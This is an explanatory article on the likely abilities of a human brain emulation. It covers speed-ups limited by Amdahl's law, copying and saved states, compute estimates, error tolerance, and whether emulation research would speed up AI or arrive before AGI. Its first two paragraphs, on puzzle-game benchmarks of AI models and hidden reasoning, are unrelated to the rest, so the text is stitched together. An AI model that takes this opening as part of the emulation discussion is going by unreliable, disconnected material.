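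Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. It improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit a model that had practised a particular type of game, but his test cannot identify what Anthropic used to train it.

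Even if a model solved every new game, its score would not show how it did so. Rothschild leaves the question of whether AI learns as people do to developmental psychology, neuroscience and studies of animals. Outsiders can see less of how Astra plays than its notes suggest. The Provider Adapter, which gave the best results, passes the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize could not read, from one move to the next.

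## Estimates of what a human brain emulation could do

A brain emulation would get its abilities from the person whose brain it copied, unlike language models, whose uneven abilities come from training. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so estimates of what an emulation could do are based on argument and calculation.

A faithful emulation of an accountant could prepare a tax return on its first day. It would also forget names, cling to old opinions and make more mistakes when tired. Any gain over the original would have to come from what people can do with software but not with a brain, such as running it faster, copying it, restoring an earlier state or editing it.

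In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes three ways for a mind to far exceed human ability. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that achieve far more together than any existing organization. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Faster hardware could make an emulation a speed superintelligence, and copying it might produce a collective one, but a quality superintelligence would require changing how the emulation thinks.

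### What a faithful copy would start with

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists several levels of success, which imply different starting abilities. A "species generic" emulation behaves and learns like a human but need not have any particular person's memories, so it might need schooling. An "individual" emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A "social role-fit" emulation can do everything that some human job requires. At the limit, it would pass a personalized Turing test, meaning that people who knew the original person could not tell whether that person or the emulation was answering them.

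Even a good copy of a brain might be impaired at first. The spinal cord stores some learned control of movement, so an emulation without the original cord might need months of simulated time to learn to use its body. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual problems within days, so the emulation would need a reasonably rich environment.

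A brain emulation's operators could deal with its tiredness by restoring a copy they saved that morning, but the emulation would then lose the day's memories. Removing sleep might be harmful, since sleep helps people retain what they learn.

### Faster thinking

The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects a typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it could do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

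However, most projects also include work that faster thinking does not shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for a delivery. A formula known as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for programs that they can only partly speed up, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If 80% of a project is thinking and thinking runs 100 times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. A project with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of laboratory work would take 20.8 days instead of 100. Even if thinking took no time, the laboratory work would still take 20 days.

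| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A fast emulation would therefore have a much larger advantage in pure mathematics than in testing drugs. The share of research time spent on experiments is not fixed, though. With more time to think, a researcher might design one decisive experiment to replace five, or find a calculation that makes the experiment unnecessary.

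The same formula weakens an argument for runaway progress. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes a "speed explosion" in which human-level machines design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next generation sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings within four years. But if 20% of the first two years goes to building factories and making chips, and that part never gets faster, every later doubling takes at least 4.8 months, so progress would still be very fast but would not become infinite.

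Physics also limits the speed of the emulation itself. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain along a fast nerve fibre. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the computers running an emulation at human speed could be that far apart without signals taking longer than they do in the brain. At 1,000 times human speed, the computers would have to be within 300 metres of one another.

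Early emulations may well be slower than people. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that a basic model the size of a human brain, run on about 14,000 graphics processors, was 120 times slower than real time. At that speed, an emulated person would take five days to do an hour's thinking. The delay came from sending signals between processors, so adding more processors would not necessarily have helped.

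### Copies and saved states

Copying emulations would make expertise cheap to reproduce. If it takes ten years to train a surgeon, a hospital could train one emulation and then copy it 1,000 times, paying only for the computers to run the copies. Hanson expects employers to copy mainly the few hundred people best suited to living and working as emulations.

Copies help most when a job splits into independent parts. Suppose the 100-day project above consists of 60 days of thinking that can be divided, 20 days of thinking that must be done in order, and 20 days in the laboratory. One emulation running at 100 times human speed finishes in 20.8 days. A hundred copies at human speed need roughly the same computing power but take 40.6 days, because they can't divide the 20 days of ordered thinking. The copies would catch up only if they could also divide the laboratory work.

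Saved states make other ways of working possible. An emulated lawyer could spend a week learning a case, save her state, and run 50 short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", to each prepare a different argument. Each would start rested and familiar with the case. However, nobody knows how to merge the memories of two copies, so the original would learn only what the others told her or wrote down. Operators could also restore a copy to its saved state after a failed experiment.

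Copies should cooperate more easily than strangers because they start with the same knowledge, vocabulary and aims. But they also share misconceptions, which makes them worse at checking one another. Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly, and half of their mistakes come from misconceptions that every copy has. All the copies are then wrong on the same 20% of questions. A vote among many copies can remove the other mistakes if those are independent, but it can't raise accuracy above 80%.

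The copies may not keep their shared aims either. Each remembers owning the same house, so they could disagree over who owns it, and their experiences differ from the moment of copying. A group of copies would still need managers, contracts and outside critics.

### How much computation a brain needs

The number and speed of copies depend on how much computation each one needs. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of simple arithmetic operations that a computer performs each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He compared several methods:

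- **Count the signals.** If a brain has 10^14 synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each spike takes 10 operations to process, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s.
- **Scale up from a part.** The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second could do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain.
- **Use the energy budget.** Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

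Carlsmith considers estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible for matching the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He calls the calculations rough and warns that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

Carlsmith's figures are for a machine that performs tasks as well as a brain, by any method. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks would make a bridge as good as an existing steel one. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own mechanisms, which is more like copying the steel bridge, and the brick estimate doesn't cover that. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would take 10^18 FLOP/s with simple spiking neurons, 10^22 with detailed electrical behaviour and 10^25 if the model also tracks chemical concentrations. Most participants at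 their 2007 workshop expected the necessary detail to lie in that range. The lowest figure may be too low, since Carlsmith notes that it seems inconsistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's own method, which gives 10^19.

If a group of computers performs C operations a second and one copy at human speed needs F, then

number of copies × speed = C / F

Ten million chips that each perform 10^14 operations a second provide 10^21 FLOP/s. If nothing else got in the way, they could run:

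| FLOP/s per copy | Basis of the estimate | At human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Matching performance, low | 100 million | 1 million |
| 10^15 | Matching performance, middle | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10^17 | Matching performance, high | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10^18 | Emulation, simple spiking neurons | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^22 | Emulation, detailed electrical behaviour | None (one at a tenth of human speed) | None |
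| 10^25 | Emulation, with chemistry | None (one at 1/10,000 of human speed) | None |

The same computers could thus run as many human-level machines as a large city has people, or less than one emulated person. The lowest estimate for emulation is 1,000 times the middle estimate for performance, which is roughly how much more computing power it would take to reproduce the brain's own method than to match what it can do.

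Memory may limit emulation more than arithmetic does. One emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses, according to a 2026 assessment of whether emulation could help with the risks of AI. At $2 an hour per chip, running it would cost $40,000 an hour. The chips could do the arithmetic faster than human speed requires, but they would have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which would limit the emulation to about five times human speed. The estimate assumes that software can discard many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model.

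### Editing a mind nobody understands

Running an emulation faster or making more copies of it would not improve the quality of each thought. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper, describes scanning brains, loading them into a computer and "then enhancing the resulting processes". Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation, however, is that engineers could copy a brain's parts and local rules without understanding how they produce intelligence. Engineers who succeeded that way would have little idea how to improve the mind they had built.

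According to a report in the magazine The New Atlantis, Chalmers argued in a talk that intelligence can keep increasing only through an "extendible" method, and that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation is one. A more accurate scan makes a copy more like the original, but it can't make the copy smarter than the original. Further increases require another method, and Chalmers considers simulated evolution the most plausible.

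Trial and error would be easier with an emulation than with a patient. Researchers could strengthen one type of synapse, test the result, and restore the saved state if it went badly. They might find a change that helps about as much as a good stimulant drug. Larger gains would be harder, because a change that improves memory might also affect mood or judgement, and some effects might take months to appear. Such experiments could also harm the emulation, if emulations can suffer.

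Adding tools is simpler than redesigning the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest connecting an emulation directly to software through its simulated body, without surgery. A connected calculator would prevent arithmetic slips such as getting 388 instead of 408, but it would also make the emulation somewhat less like a human.

### Which errors would matter

An emulation doesn't have to be exact, because brains are noisy. If an error is smaller than the brain's own noise, the emulation does something the original might also have done. Its thoughts would soon diverge from the original's, but the original brain's thoughts would also differ if it could live the same morning twice.

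Sandberg and Bostrom's central assumption is scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour does not depend on details below a certain level. Engineers can predict the light from a laser without following every atom. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small swirls affect large ones, so a modeller cannot safely ignore the details below any level. It is an open question whether the brain is more like the laser or the fluid. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, but this does not show that a person's arithmetic or judgement depends on any one neuron.

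The type of error probably matters more than the number of errors:

| Error | Likely effect on ability | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Small random errors in synapse strength | Little or none | Perhaps never |
| Inhibition too weak throughout the brain | Activity like a seizure, and no useful thought | Within seconds |
| Connections that cannot change | Old skills survive, but lasting new memories do not form | Within minutes or hours |
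| Slightly wrong rules for learning | Gradual changes in memory, mood or judgement | After days or months |

People can lose a large piece of brain tissue and still think and speak, while even a small dose of some drugs affects everyone who takes it. This suggests that a slight error repeated at every synapse could do more damage than a large gap in one region. Such an error could also grow. If a faulty learning rule strengthened some synapses by an extra 1% each day, they would be about 38 times too strong after a year (1.01^365 ≈ 38), unless something corrected them. Real brains have mechanisms that keep activity stable, so an emulation would need to copy those too.

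Schons therefore sets a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation than the minimal definition that he and Zanichelli's team used elsewhere. He requires the emulation to include the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals, and neurons with several compartments.

Testing a human emulation would be difficult because scanning destroys the original brain. Researchers would have to test the person thoroughly before the scan, preferably several times, since a person's scores vary from day to day. The emulation's scores should then differ from the person's by no more than the person's own scores differ from one another. Researchers would also need to run a long trial, because an emulation whose neural connections could not change might do well in an interview but fail at a month-long project.

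Sandberg and Bostrom propose checking the method on smaller brains. Researchers could simulate the same circuit at several levels of detail and see when removing detail changes its behaviour. They could also generate an artificial brain with known wiring, produce fake scans of it, and see whether their software recovers that wiring from them.

An emulation's likeness to the original person and its abilities need separate tests. An emulation of an accountant might lose the person's sense of humour and fail the personalized Turing test but still be good at accounting, or it might sound exactly like the person but be unable to learn a new tax law.

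### What partial success would produce

Some writers on AI risk argue that emulation research would produce powerful AI before it produced an emulated person. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Emulating a person requires getting many things right, including wiring, types of neuron, chemical signals and the rules of learning.
2. Researchers will understand some of these long before they understand all of them.
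3. Part of that knowledge, such as an efficient learning rule, would be useful in AI without the rest.
4. AI companies have the money and skill to exploit it, so a non-human system would come first.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept part of this, writing that simulations of the cortex's small circuits and learning rules could help AI if they worked as a general learning system. The pressure to finish an emulation may also make it less human. Engineers can train a neural network to fill in for missing measurements, but finding a component that works is easier than finding one that works the way the brain's does. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then learn in an increasingly alien way.

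A brain emulation project would probably produce something AI companies could use, even if it aimed to copy the brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to decide which data to collect, and a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of it.

A more limited reply is that mapping connections is safe as long as nobody works out the learning rules. This reply is plausible for AI companies, which need learning methods more than they need a map of one person's brain. But researchers who wanted an emulation that could learn would eventually have to find the rules.

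The 2026 assessment rates neuroscience as a strong influence on only two of the 20 major innovations in neural networks it lists, both from before 1990. It finds a weak influence on five and none on the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its central estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation would speed up AI by less than a day for each year remaining before AGI.

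Supporters of the argument answer that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience because neuroscientists have not yet discovered how brains learn. The historical record can't rule that out, because it includes no case in which they had made that discovery. But AI companies have made rapid progress without this knowledge, so a discovery would have to improve on methods that already work well. The disagreement is mainly about how much an efficient learning rule would add. People learn language from far fewer words than models do, which suggests that the brain has something worth copying, though part of the advantage may come from evolved structure rather than a general learning rule.

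### Whether emulation could arrive in time

The 2026 assessment concludes that a human brain emulation is very unlikely to exist before AGI. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while the scans and models needed to emulate a human brain are still missing.

Advanced AI could speed up only some of the work, so Amdahl's law applies here too. An AI might design experiments and trace neurons almost instantly, but neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and preparing a human brain for scanning takes at least several weeks. Scanning it within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first. The assessment estimates that human brain emulation would arrive about six months after AGI if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year after.

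By then, emulations would have to compete with AI on price. An emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run and work at up to five times human speed, so the work a skilled professional does in an hour for $200 would cost 40 to 200 times as much. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model. This comparison is useful only if the models could do the same work, which they could if AGI already exists, as the assessment assumes.

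These numbers are rough. The author used a language model for many of the calculations, and better chips or simpler neuron models could greatly reduce the cost. A thousandfold reduction would lower an emulation's cost to $40 an hour, well below the professional's fee. Even at that price, an emulation would probably not beat AI on ordinary work, because engineers could use the same chips for systems that don't have to reproduce a brain. Emulations would be worth having mainly where a particular person's memories, values or judgement mattered.

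Human brain emulation could also arrive before more advanced AI if governments agreed to stop developing such AI and allowed emulation research to continue. The author considers this the best case for investing in emulation now, but puts the chance that emulations are useful for safety and such a pause holds at only about 1%. Even in that scenario, spending $100 million in advance would bring the first human emulation forward by an estimated nine days.
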